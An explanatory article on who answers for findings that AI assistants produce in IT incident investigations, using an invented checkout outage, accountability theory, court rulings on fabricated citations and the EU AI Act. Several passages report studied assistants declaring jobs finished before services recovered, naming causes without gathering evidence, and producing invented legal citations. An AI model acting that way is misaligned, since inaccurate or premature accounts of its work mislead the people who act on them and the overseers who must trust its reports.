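# Accountability for investigations carried out through an AI assistant

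## What changes when an assistant does the looking

Accountability for AI-assisted investigations concerns who must explain and justify a finding when a person reached it by asking an AI assistant instead of reading the records. The assistant is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can run tools such as log searches and database queries. Someone asks it why a service failed, whether a security alert means an attack, or what risk an event carries. The model selects records, runs the searches and writes a summary, and the person decides what to do based on that summary.

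Much of the published evidence comes from large online services, where on-call engineers have to find out quickly why something has broken. They have usually done this by reading dashboards (pages of charts) and logs (timestamped messages that programs write as they run). Assistants now do part of that reading. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, opened its version to general use in July 2026. In *Assistant Investigations is now generally available in Grafana Cloud* (2026), the company describes how an alert can start an investigation before anyone asks for one.

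An engineer who reads the logs herself chooses where to look and what to ignore, and her manager can ask her about those choices afterwards. When an assistant reads the logs, the model makes some of those choices. Others are made by the configurer, the person or team that sets the assistant's instructions and access, or by the provider, the company that supplies the assistant or its model. The asker, who typed the question and received the answer, may have made hardly any of them. The deployer, the organisation that put the assistant to use, must still account for its own actions based on the answer.

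### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever may demand an account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition suits an inquiry into a particular decision because it is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" can mean anything from openness to good management.

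Bovens deliberately includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes it, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Informal consequences such as bad publicity can be enough, and the forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman may only be able to expose a failure and leave it to parliament to pressure the minister.

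The parts of accountability are easy to identify for an on-call engineer. She answers to the head of operations for her decision to change a live system, because her job obliges her to. If her explanation is poor, she may face anything from an awkward meeting to dismissal.

Causing a bad outcome is different from being accountable for it. Olsen (2015), quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as part of accountability, alongside applying standards to conduct and having the means to sanction it. A worn-out disk can cause an outage, but nobody can demand reasons from a disk. A director who had no direct part in the outage may still have to answer for it; Bovens describes organisations in which the highest official takes the blame before outsiders and then questions subordinates in private.

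Bovens defines the actor who must answer to a forum as a person or an organisation. An assistant can give fluent reasons on request, but a forum has no way to discipline it. Under this definition, the duty to answer stays with the people and organisations around the assistant, however the work was divided.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability. Courts are one of several kinds of forum, they judge by detailed legal standards, and they can impose consequences such as fines or damages. An engineer can owe her manager an explanation for a careless repair that would never reach court. A company may have to compensate its customers even when none of its staff behaved badly.

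*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

The claim holds for the paper's own sense of accountability, under which an auditor must be able to check the system's conduct against the rules and establish who was responsible for any breach. Bovens's sense is wider, and under it a manager with poor records can still summon the engineer, hear her out and discipline her, though the judgement will be worse. Good records also do not create accountability by themselves. Bovens makes this point about transparency, which gives a forum information but does not necessarily involve scrutiny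 by anyone in particular. A company could keep a perfect log of everything its assistant did and have nobody whose job is to explain it.

### How an assistant runs an investigation

Before anyone asks a question, the configurer writes a system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every conversation) and decides which data the tools can reach. *Grafana Investigations* describes a Grafana Labs product in which customers can add "rules" that always apply, for example about which measurements to prefer. They can also add "skills", such as written troubleshooting procedures, which the assistant looks up when they seem relevant. The model then works from the retrieved document as well as the question.

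Grafana Labs advises users to state the symptom, the impact, the affected services and the time range in their question. If they leave these out, the model chooses them.

The assistant investigates in a loop. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps: the model reasons about the problem, issues a tool call, receives the result, and uses it to reason about the next step. A tool call is a structured request, such as "return the error messages from this service between these times". The paper's experiments also required the model to attach a justification to each call, which not every product does.

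*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how one step depends on the last. The model receives only a report that payments are failing on a ticket-booking site. To make progress, it has to ask which services the payment service relies on, pick the order service from the list, and request that service's logs, which show a database refusing new records. If the model picks a different service, it may never receive the messages that matter. A model's only information about the system comes from its instructions, the question and the tool results.

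Some products split the work among several agents. *Introducing Assistant Investigations* (Grafana Labs, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans, specialist agents that search different kinds of data at the same time, and another agent that compiles the report. The report now includes a leading hypothesis, the query results behind it, and recommended next steps ranked by confidence. It marks risky steps, such as restoring an older version of the software, as needing approval.

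Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, rank assistants by how much they may do on their own, from those that only read and summarise to those that continuously change live systems and check the results. They found the evidence comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis and much less complete for assistants that make changes. An assistant that makes no changes can still do harm, because people act on what it reports.

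### An invented night at an online shop

In an invented case, checkout errors at an online shop reach 4.2% at 02:10, and an alert wakes the engineer on call. She asks the assistant what is wrong. It makes 14 tool calls in three minutes but reads only three of five log sources, because it has no access to the payment gateway, the system that passes card payments to the banks. In its summary, the assistant names the latest software release as the cause. The engineer rolls back to the previous version, but the errors continue.

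The true cause is an expired certificate at the payment gateway. A certificate is a file that one computer uses to prove its identity to another, and other computers refuse the connection once it expires. The outage lasts 47 minutes longer than necessary.

The answer was wrong, but it was a reasonable guess. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's slides on the study (2023), faulty code caused 27.0% of them, faulty configuration 12.5% and deployment errors 13.2%. Rolling back was the most common remedy, at 22.4%.

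Those three causes add up to a little over half. Even if the newest release had introduced all of them, which is unlikely, a responder who always blamed it would have been wrong in 47% of cases. The figures describe one service, and the researchers left out about 35% of incidents because the write-ups were incomplete, so the exact shares will differ elsewhere.

A mistaken rollback does harm beyond the lost time. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how people respond to software incidents, describes rollback as a natural response when a deployment triggered the problem, but a blunt one, since it can also remove other changes that were working.

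### The same night at the dashboards

Without the assistant, the engineer opens the checkout dashboard, which a colleague designed. She sees the error line climbing and perhaps a marker where the release went out. She searches the checkout service's logs. Whether she goes on to check the payment gateway depends on whether the dashboard shows it, whether her login gives her access to its logs, and whether she thinks of it at that hour. She may find the certificate in ten minutes, or she may roll back the release for the same reason given in the assistant's summary.

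So the dashboard version won't necessarily give a better result. Both versions involve the same choices, but different people or systems make them.

| Choice | Engineer at dashboards | Engineer with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources to read | The engineer, among the charts that the designer included and the logs that her login opens | The model, within the access and rules that the configurer set |
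| Which time window | The engineer, often starting from the dashboard's default | The asker if she states one, otherwise the model |
| Which query to run | The designer for the saved charts, the engineer for anything she types | The model |
| What to discard | The engineer by eye, and the designer through filters and averages | The model when it writes the summary, and whoever built the tools when they trim the results |
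| When to stop | The engineer | The model, or a limit that the configurer or provider set |
| How sure to sound | The engineer, in her own words | The model, in its wording and any confidence score |

The decision in the first row caused the damage at the online shop. The configurer had chosen to leave out the payment gateway before that night, perhaps for an excellent reason, since payment records are sensitive. An engineer who tries to open the gateway's logs and is refused knows she has not checked them, but if she reads a summary instead, she knows this only if the summary mentions the gap. An assistant can also miss a source it has access to. Grafana Labs tells its customers that connecting a data source does not make it part of every investigation, and that they should write rules or skills to explain when to query it.

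Evidence can be discarded before the model receives any input. To fit the logs into the model's limited input, Riddell and colleagues replaced frequent messages from a component with the first occurrence. This was sensible, but it was also a decision about evidence that neither the asker nor the model made. A dashboard designer makes a very similar decision when a chart shows a five-minute average.

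The most worrying experimental results concern when an assistant stops investigating. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 wrong diagnoses by a simple single-model assistant. In 57 of them, the model stopped reasoning before it reached the true cause, which the analysis links to a tendency to favour early, plausible explanations. In another 35, the model included the true cause in its answer but ranked it below others. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often the assistant is wrong, but the pattern fits the checkout case rather well.

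An assistant can also reach a correct answer without gathering enough evidence. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on recorded failures and defined in advance which facts would justify each diagnosis. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the right cause without collecting those facts in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on the other. The person who asked cannot tell such an answer from a well-supported one without checking the evidence behind it.

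Newer models still have this problem. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software on 20 repair tasks in running applications, most of them with more than one fault, and the best combination succeeded 64.3% of the time. In 1,638 attempts the assistant carried out every action in the reference solution, but 340 of those attempts failed only because it declared the job finished before the service had recovered. The study tested repair rather than diagnosis, so it bears on the checkout case only indirectly, but both involve a failure to judge whether enough checking has been done.

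### What the assistant gives in return

The obvious attraction is speed. In *A tale of two incident responses* (2026), Grafana Labs describes one of its own incidents, in which the assistant and the on-call engineers worked on the same problem separately. The assistant found the root cause in eight minutes, 20 minutes before the engineers did, and gave its answer a confidence of 0.91. The cause was a database query that an AI tool had written and that had passed both automated tests and human review.

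This is a single case, and the company that sells the product chose it. Grafana Labs concedes that the engineers spent most of their time establishing whether their own release was the cause, and they were also reverting releases and restarting systems. The confidence score of 0.91 is hard to use, because one success cannot establish whether answers with that score are right about 91 times in 100. A recent release did cause this incident, and the assistant did better than guess, since it identified the function at fault. But the incident doesn't show how the assistant would perform in a case like the online shop's, where the release was not the cause.

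For accountability, the stronger argument for assistants is the record they can leave. People who investigate using dashboards leave very little, so a company that asks an engineer the next morning which charts she looked at will mostly get what she remembers. *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity* (Sruthi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied how engineers track down faults and found that reports written after an incident usually give the cause and the fix but omit the steps the engineer took to find them. From more than 63,000 web pages, it drew 93 accounts detailed enough to study, which averaged about 19 steps each. Even one of these detailed accounts left out a mistake in its author's reasoning.

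When an assistant investigates, software can record each tool call and its result as it happens. Wang and colleagues needed their test system's record of every step to detect that GPT-5 had been right on thin evidence, a check nobody could run on an engineer's memory. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also recorded all tool calls while assistants looked after live applications, and computed every score afterwards from the recorded evidence.

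Products in ordinary use may record less than research systems do. Grafana Labs advertises each conversation's history of tool use and reasoning as a complete audit trail, but according to its documentation, the transcript omits answers to side questions asked while an investigation runs. Nian and colleagues found that the logs of most deployed systems often lack retries and approvals. Even a partial log of tool calls would help at the online shop. The head of operations could see within minutes that none of the 14 calls had reached the payment gateway, and then ask the configurer why the access was missing and the engineer why she acted without it.

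## Naming the people who answer for the result

The morning after the outage, the head of operations at the online shop has two people to interview, and both have decent excuses. The person who configured the assistant never saw the engineer's question, and the engineer hadn't seen the list of what the assistant could read. Unless someone settled beforehand who answers for which choice, they will spend the meeting discussing whose job it was.

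Few organisations seem to have settled who answers for the result of an investigation carried out through an AI assistant. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, states that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor. A security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) wondered whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake.

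Before anyone uses the assistant, an organisation can test who should answer for a choice by asking what each candidate could know, including what they could find out with reasonable effort, and what they could change. These tests address two common excuses, "I didn't know" and "I couldn't have done anything about it". A person who passes both tests for a choice can fairly answer for it. If someone fails, the organisation can pick somebody else or give that person the missing information or power.

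### Six candidates

One reason to hold the asker accountable is that nothing happens to the live system until she acts. She knows the shop is losing orders, and before she touches the release she can ask the assistant what it did not read and phone the payments team. But she is under time pressure during a live outage, with a fluent summary and no list of unread sources. She did not choose the searches and cannot give the assistant access to the gateway's logs. It is fair to hold her accountable for the wording of her question and for the rollback, but not for the search.

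A reviewer checks the answer before or after someone relies on it, with fresh eyes and no task at that moment except finding faults. This does little good if the reviewer reads the same summary on a phone and taps "approve". Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that writers on the subject call for human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. A reviewer can answer for the check only if they can see the tool results and stop the rollback.

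The configurer is the strongest candidate to answer for most of what went wrong at the shop. This person had time to think when choosing the sources, and could have connected the gateway or instructed the assistant to list whatever it had not read. But no configurer can foresee every question or predict which query the model will run, and providers update models and built-in instructions after release. The configurer can therefore answer for the access, the instructions and the testing, but nobody can reasonably expect them to predict each tool call.

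People can easily forget the data owner, who decides who may read a set of records. At the shop, this is the payments manager, who knows what the gateway logs contain and could approve a copy without card details. But the manager never saw the engineer's question. If nobody explained that the assistant would diagnose checkout failures, the manager could hardly know how refusing access would affect that work.

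The deploying organisation has the widest powers. It bought the assistant and gains from the faster answers, it can change every setting or stop using the product, and it will still exist when the configurer has moved to another job. But an organisation knows only what its people know, and saying "the company takes responsibility" can be a way of ensuring that no one in particular does. Outsiders may be content with an answer from the company, but a specific person inside it needs to hold the duty, usually the executive who approved the assistant.

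That leaves the provider, which can see failures across many customers and change how readily the model stops searching. One engineer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues felt unable to act on a model's biases because they came from the training data and the company behind it. But the provider does not know that this shop left out its payment gateway, or that a rollback there would be costly. The shop can usually hold the provider to account only through the contract or the courts, although statutes may add duties that a contract cannot remove. Somebody inside the shop must therefore answer for choosing the provider and for what the shop asked it to disclose.

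### Many hands, and a disputed gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson defended holding individuals responsible, with allowance for ignorance and compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the official who objected like the one who caused the harm.

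Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three barriers: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. All three have returned with language models. The excuse about bugs may even look stronger now, since Chaturvedi and colleagues cite formal results that some invented output is unavoidable. They conclude that organisations must govern the problem instead of waiting for it to disappear, which seems right, because organisations can plan for a flaw they expect.

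Nissenbaum also wanted to keep accountability separate from compensation, and favoured strict liability for consumer software, where the producer pays for harm even if nobody proves fault. That would help injured customers, but the shop wouldn't learn from it which of its choices to change.

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can control what happens. In his view, a learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so its maker and operator cannot, in principle, predict or control what it will do. It would be unjust to hold them responsible for such behaviour, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. He concludes that society must either give up these machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

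Matthias's argument is weak where it moves from a single output to the whole arrangement. The person who configured the assistant could not have predicted the 14 tool calls, but could have known that assistants sometimes settle on an early, plausible cause, and that this one could not read the gateway. Similarly, an employer can't predict every mistake a new recruit will make, but still answers for what the recruit was allowed to do. The argument still holds only when everyone took reasonable care and the answer was wrong anyway.

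Daniel Tigard denies that even this leaves a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that "responsibility" covers several practices, including judging a person's character, demanding their reasons and imposing sanctions, and that the others can continue if one has no proper target. His argument works for the duty to explain, since an organisation can always appoint somebody to say what happened and put it right. It works less well for blame, because finding a person to hold responsible does not show that the person deserves it.

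### The nearest person, nobody, or whoever is downstream

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the unfair version in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

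The engineer at the shop could easily be treated as a crumple zone. A policy that "the human always makes the final decision" would blame her for the whole failure, though she could inspect very little of what produced the answer. But a crumple zone involves a mismatch between blame and control, and she did have some control. She would deserve criticism if the summary had listed two unread sources and she had rolled back without looking at them.

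Dan Davies describes the opposite failure, the accountability sink, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A sink is an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that leaves nobody responsible for a decision. People harmed by the decision cannot reach anyone able to change it, and those who designed the process never hear that it went wrong. Large organisations cannot avoid delegating some decisions this way, but the arrangement becomes a sink when the staff who apply a rule cannot reach anyone able to revise it. An assistant can serve as a sink and a crumple zone at once, as when customers are told that the system made an error and the engineer gets a warning.

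In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) applies Promise Theory, an account of cooperation between independent agents, which can be people or programs. Its basic rule is that no agent can make promises on behalf of another. Whoever receives an offer decides whether to accept it, so the receiver is responsible for accepting it.

Applying the rule to an assistant produces a chain of responsibility. The model is responsible for accepting a prompt, and the software around the model is responsible for acting on the reply. Each tool's settings determine whether it grants a request. The owner is ultimately responsible for the assistant, and the end user is ultimately responsible for using the chain at all.

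This rule is sensible because it requires anyone who can still refuse the output to check it, and it prevents the configurer from passing along bad output with the excuse that the model wrote it. But acceptance means little when the receiver cannot judge what is offered. A strict reading of the rule would also put much of the blame on the engineer, as Elish warns. Burgess does keep providers responsible for serious bugs, and allows that evidence of negligent policies by whoever makes or accepts an offer could shift the balance of responsibility.

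He also suggests that society could come to treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. As long as no forum can discipline an assistant, naming it as the party that answers for the result would create a near-perfect accountability sink.

### What courts have decided

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected a strict downstream rule in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply within 90 days. Another page on the site said the opposite, and the airline refused the refund.

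Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also said the passenger could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another.

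The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it had used. Still, the reasoning fits the two tests, since the company could have corrected the chatbot and the passenger had no reason to doubt it. The tribunal decided only that the company answers to its customer, not whether anyone inside Air Canada had to explain the mistake.

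Courts treat lawyers differently, because a lawyer can look a case up. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two sets of false citations in England, the High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check it against authoritative sources. The court compared this to relying on a trainee's work.

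In the first matter, a junior barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without recognising them. The court considered that she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It chose not to begin contempt proceedings, partly because those proceedings could not deal with possible failings by the people who had trained and supervised her.

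What happened to her colleagues is more instructive for anyone drawing up a list of roles:

| Role | What the person knew or could do | What the High Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Barrister | Wrote the document and could have checked the cases free of charge | Referred her to her regulator; an earlier judge had ordered her to pay £2,000 |
| Paralegal | Passed each problem to her supervisor or the barrister and followed instructions | Found her not at fault "in any way" |
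| Supervising solicitor | Received a clear letter stating that the cases did not exist | Called his response inadequate and referred him to his regulator |
| Barrister's supervisors | Controlled her training and the work she received | Asked the regulator to examine whether they had met their obligations |

The High Court cleared the paralegal because it had records that an earlier judge had not seen. The earlier judge had seen only that a disastrous email went out under her name. Internal emails and notes of calls showed that the barrister had drafted the email and the solicitor had approved it. But the barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice and could not show where the citations came from.

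In the second matter, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client accepted the blame and tried to absolve the solicitor, but the court still held the solicitor responsible because checking citations was his job. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that future hearings could examine whether they had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

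*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the count was 2,334 on 23 November 2026. It includes cases involving lawyers and people who represented themselves, but excludes those in which nobody noticed the invented material. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is especially high.

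Sanctions usually fall on whoever signed or filed the document, but judges distinguish between the people involved. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a case in which the court spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but made the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, pay $2,500 himself.

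Most of these cases concern invented law, which anyone can look up, but the shop's problem is closer to invented facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer whose appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer could have checked the testimony against the trial record. An engineer whose assistant could not read the relevant logs has no such record to check, so the strict rule for lawyers applies to her only for findings whose evidence she can open.

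### A refund without a named culprit

The consulting firm Deloitte had the same problem in an actual investigation. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired it to examine whether a system for enforcing welfare conditions worked as intended. According to Paoli (2025), the final report cited research papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither the firm nor the department caught these errors before a welfare academic noticed them and told a journalist.

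In the correspondence published with Rishniw's *Urgent response requested* (2025), the department's deputy secretary demanded an explanation from Deloitte. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use particular AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations, and admitted to another department that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte's policy required staff to tell the client, but they had not. The deputy secretary asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

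Deloitte refunded a little over a fifth of the contract, which was worth about A$440,000 according to CFO Dive. The chief executive apologised on behalf of the firm and took responsibility for a failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm stood by its findings and recommendations throughout.

As an account from a company to its client, this was fairly complete. It included an explanation, a correction, an apology and a payment. It did not name any reviewer or anyone who had chosen to use AI for the citations. Deloitte may have dealt with them privately, and a client does not necessarily need their names. The department also had its own part to explain, since it had accepted the report. Burgess's rule is a useful reminder here that a customer with expert staff is better able to check than a bereaved airline passenger.

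The episode also shows that a list of roles has to cover uses nobody approved. People also don't always set out to use an assistant. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report on a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

### Whom people blame

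Formal rulings are rare, and most people who use an assistant at work will be judged informally first. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how such judgement works in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The cases differed in whether an AI had also read the scan and, if so, whether it had found the abnormality.

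About 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the brain bleed and the radiologist had not, compared with 56% when no AI was involved and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. For the cancer, the figures were about 79%, 65% and 64%. Compared with cases where no AI was involved, participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI, but there was no statistically clear decrease when the radiologist had agreed with a mistaken one.

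In the brain-bleed case, support for the patient fell from 73% to about 49% once participants learned how often the AI's positive findings were false. The participants were individuals reading short fictional cases, without lawyers or jury deliberation, and the results may not carry over to engineering. But they suggest that an engineer who expects to be judged like the radiologist will hesitate to overrule the assistant, even when she has good grounds, unless her organisation has told everyone how often the assistant is wrong.

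Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks. Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of the risks put to them. Some said one cause was that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. One manager predicted that staff would skip a review because the tool had worked well, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions and nobody had noticed the change.

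Customers are unlikely to be so relaxed. The security chief who had asked who would be responsible imagined telling a client that attackers had got through because a model made a mistake: "They won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability." The study records opinions, many about hypothetical events, and its researchers concede that they lack the data to explain how roles and accountability interact. But if sharing a decision weakens people's sense of duty, as these practitioners believe, naming "the team and the assistant" as responsible for it would weaken that sense further.

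### A table for the checkout assistant

The shop should therefore assign each choice to one role before the next outage. In the table below, the monitoring lead is the configurer, the payments manager owns the gateway's data, and the head of operations answers for the company. A second on-call engineer acts as reviewer, a role the shop did not have on the night of the outage. "Consulted" means that the person assigned the choice must ask for the other person's view, in advance for standing choices and during the outage for urgent ones.

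| Choice | Role that answers | Role to consult | What the first role must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow engineers to rely on the assistant in an outage | Head of operations | Monitoring lead | What testing justified this, and which uses are off limits |
| Choose the provider and accept its model updates | Head of operations | Provider's account manager | What the provider disclosed about errors, and who retested after the last update |
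| Connect log sources to the assistant | Monitoring lead | Payments manager | Why it could read only three of five |
| Refuse or limit access to gateway logs | Payments manager | Monitoring lead | Why a filtered copy with certificate warnings would not do |
| Word the question and set the time range | On-call engineer | Second on-call engineer | What she asked, and what she left the model to fill in |
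| Set the rules by which the model picks its queries | Monitoring lead | Checkout team lead | Which instructions and tests lay behind the 14 tool calls |
| Decide what the summary must include | Monitoring lead | On-call engineer | Why it did not mention the unread sources |
| Set the conditions for ending the search | Monitoring lead | Provider's support engineer | Why the assistant could name a cause without ruling out the gateway |
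| Roll back the release | On-call engineer | Second on-call engineer | What evidence she had besides the summary |
| Check the diagnosis | Second on-call engineer | Payments manager | Which tool results were opened, and what was still unchecked |
| Explain the outage to customers | Head of operations | Monitoring lead | What failed, and what has changed since |

The model made several of these choices on the night, but it is not listed in the second column. The monitoring lead answers for the conditions under which the model chose, which is about as much as a person can know and control. This gives the monitoring lead four of the eleven rows. If the monitoring lead lacks the time to test the assistant or the authority to change its instructions, the head of operations has to provide what is missing, take over those rows or withdraw the assistant.

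Consultation must not be used to share the blame. The payments manager can object to a plan for the gateway logs, and the monitoring lead should record the objection, but the same person still answers for the connection. Each role also needs a named person and a deputy, because a row that lists the assistant or someone who has left gives no one to answer for that role.

Some rows depend on others. The engineer can fairly answer for the rollback only if the summary lists the sources the assistant did not read, and the monitoring lead decides whether the summary includes that list. Before asking the engineer to accept her rows, the shop should show her a sample summary and ask whether she could defend a rollback based on it.

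## What the law requires of the organisation

The online shop can assign the roles in its table largely as it likes, because hardly any law specifies who must diagnose a failed checkout. A benefits office that uses the same kind of assistant to investigate whether a claimant hid income has much less freedom. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act and sector-specific rules can determine who must check the answer, which records the office must keep and who may demand an explanation.

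An organisation's legal duties depend mostly on what people do with the assistant's answers, even when the technology is the same. The organisation should therefore examine each use of the assistant instead of classifying the product once.

### Finding which duties apply

Three questions identify most of the duties:

1. Does the answer feed a decision about a person, such as refusing a loan, stopping a benefit or dismissing an employee? If so, start with the rules on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, or with the UK's version of them.
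2. Does the AI Act class the use as high-risk? Annex III to the Act lists the main areas. The examples in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* include jobs, schooling, policing, migration, the courts and access to essential services. Annex I adds AI in products that already have their own safety laws.
3. Does a sector rule name an individual who must answer, or prescribe a record? Californian police forces and British banks both have such rules.

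For the shop on the night of the outage, the answer to all three questions is no. The assistant was looking for the cause of a technical fault, and nobody used its summary to decide anything about a person. A purely technical investigation like this usually falls outside the high-risk rules.

National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the AI Act's Annex III areas. For an organisation that runs a data centre or a power network, that entry covers only AI intended as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, narrows the term to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Its recitals exclude tools meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency. The AI Act's own recitals also exclude components used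 only for cybersecurity, which helps a team investigating whether an alert means an attack.

A new question can change how the Act classifies the assistant. The provider sold it for finding faults, but the head of operations might ask it which engineer causes the most failed releases. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out Article 25 of the Act, under which a deployer takes on the provider's duties in certain cases, including when it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A monthly ranking of engineers could amount to such a change, though a single idle question may not.

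The shop still has some legal duties even if the answer to all three questions is no. If it operates in the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act applies whatever the level of risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, deployers must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. Showing engineers which sources the assistant cannot read would be a sensible start.

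The GDPR also applies when the logs contain personal data, such as customers' names or network addresses. Under Article 33, an organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must document every breach. An assistant that mistakes an intrusion for a faulty release could therefore cause a legal problem as well as a technical one. In a separate part of its reform package, the European Commission has proposed loosening this deadline and rewording the rules on automated decisions. The security company usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

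### The high-risk rules and their new dates

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. Five articles matter most for an assistant-mediated investigation:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies to Annex III uses from |
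|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 19, provider's logs | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26, deployer's duties | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and inform people | 2 December 2027 |
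| 86, explanation | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | 2 August 2026, with a complication discussed below |

For AI in products covered by Annex I, the first four articles apply from 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that replaces the model behind an assistant will have to judge whether the replacement is a substantial modification. An assistant that an insurer buys in November 2027 could therefore lose its exemption soon afterwards.

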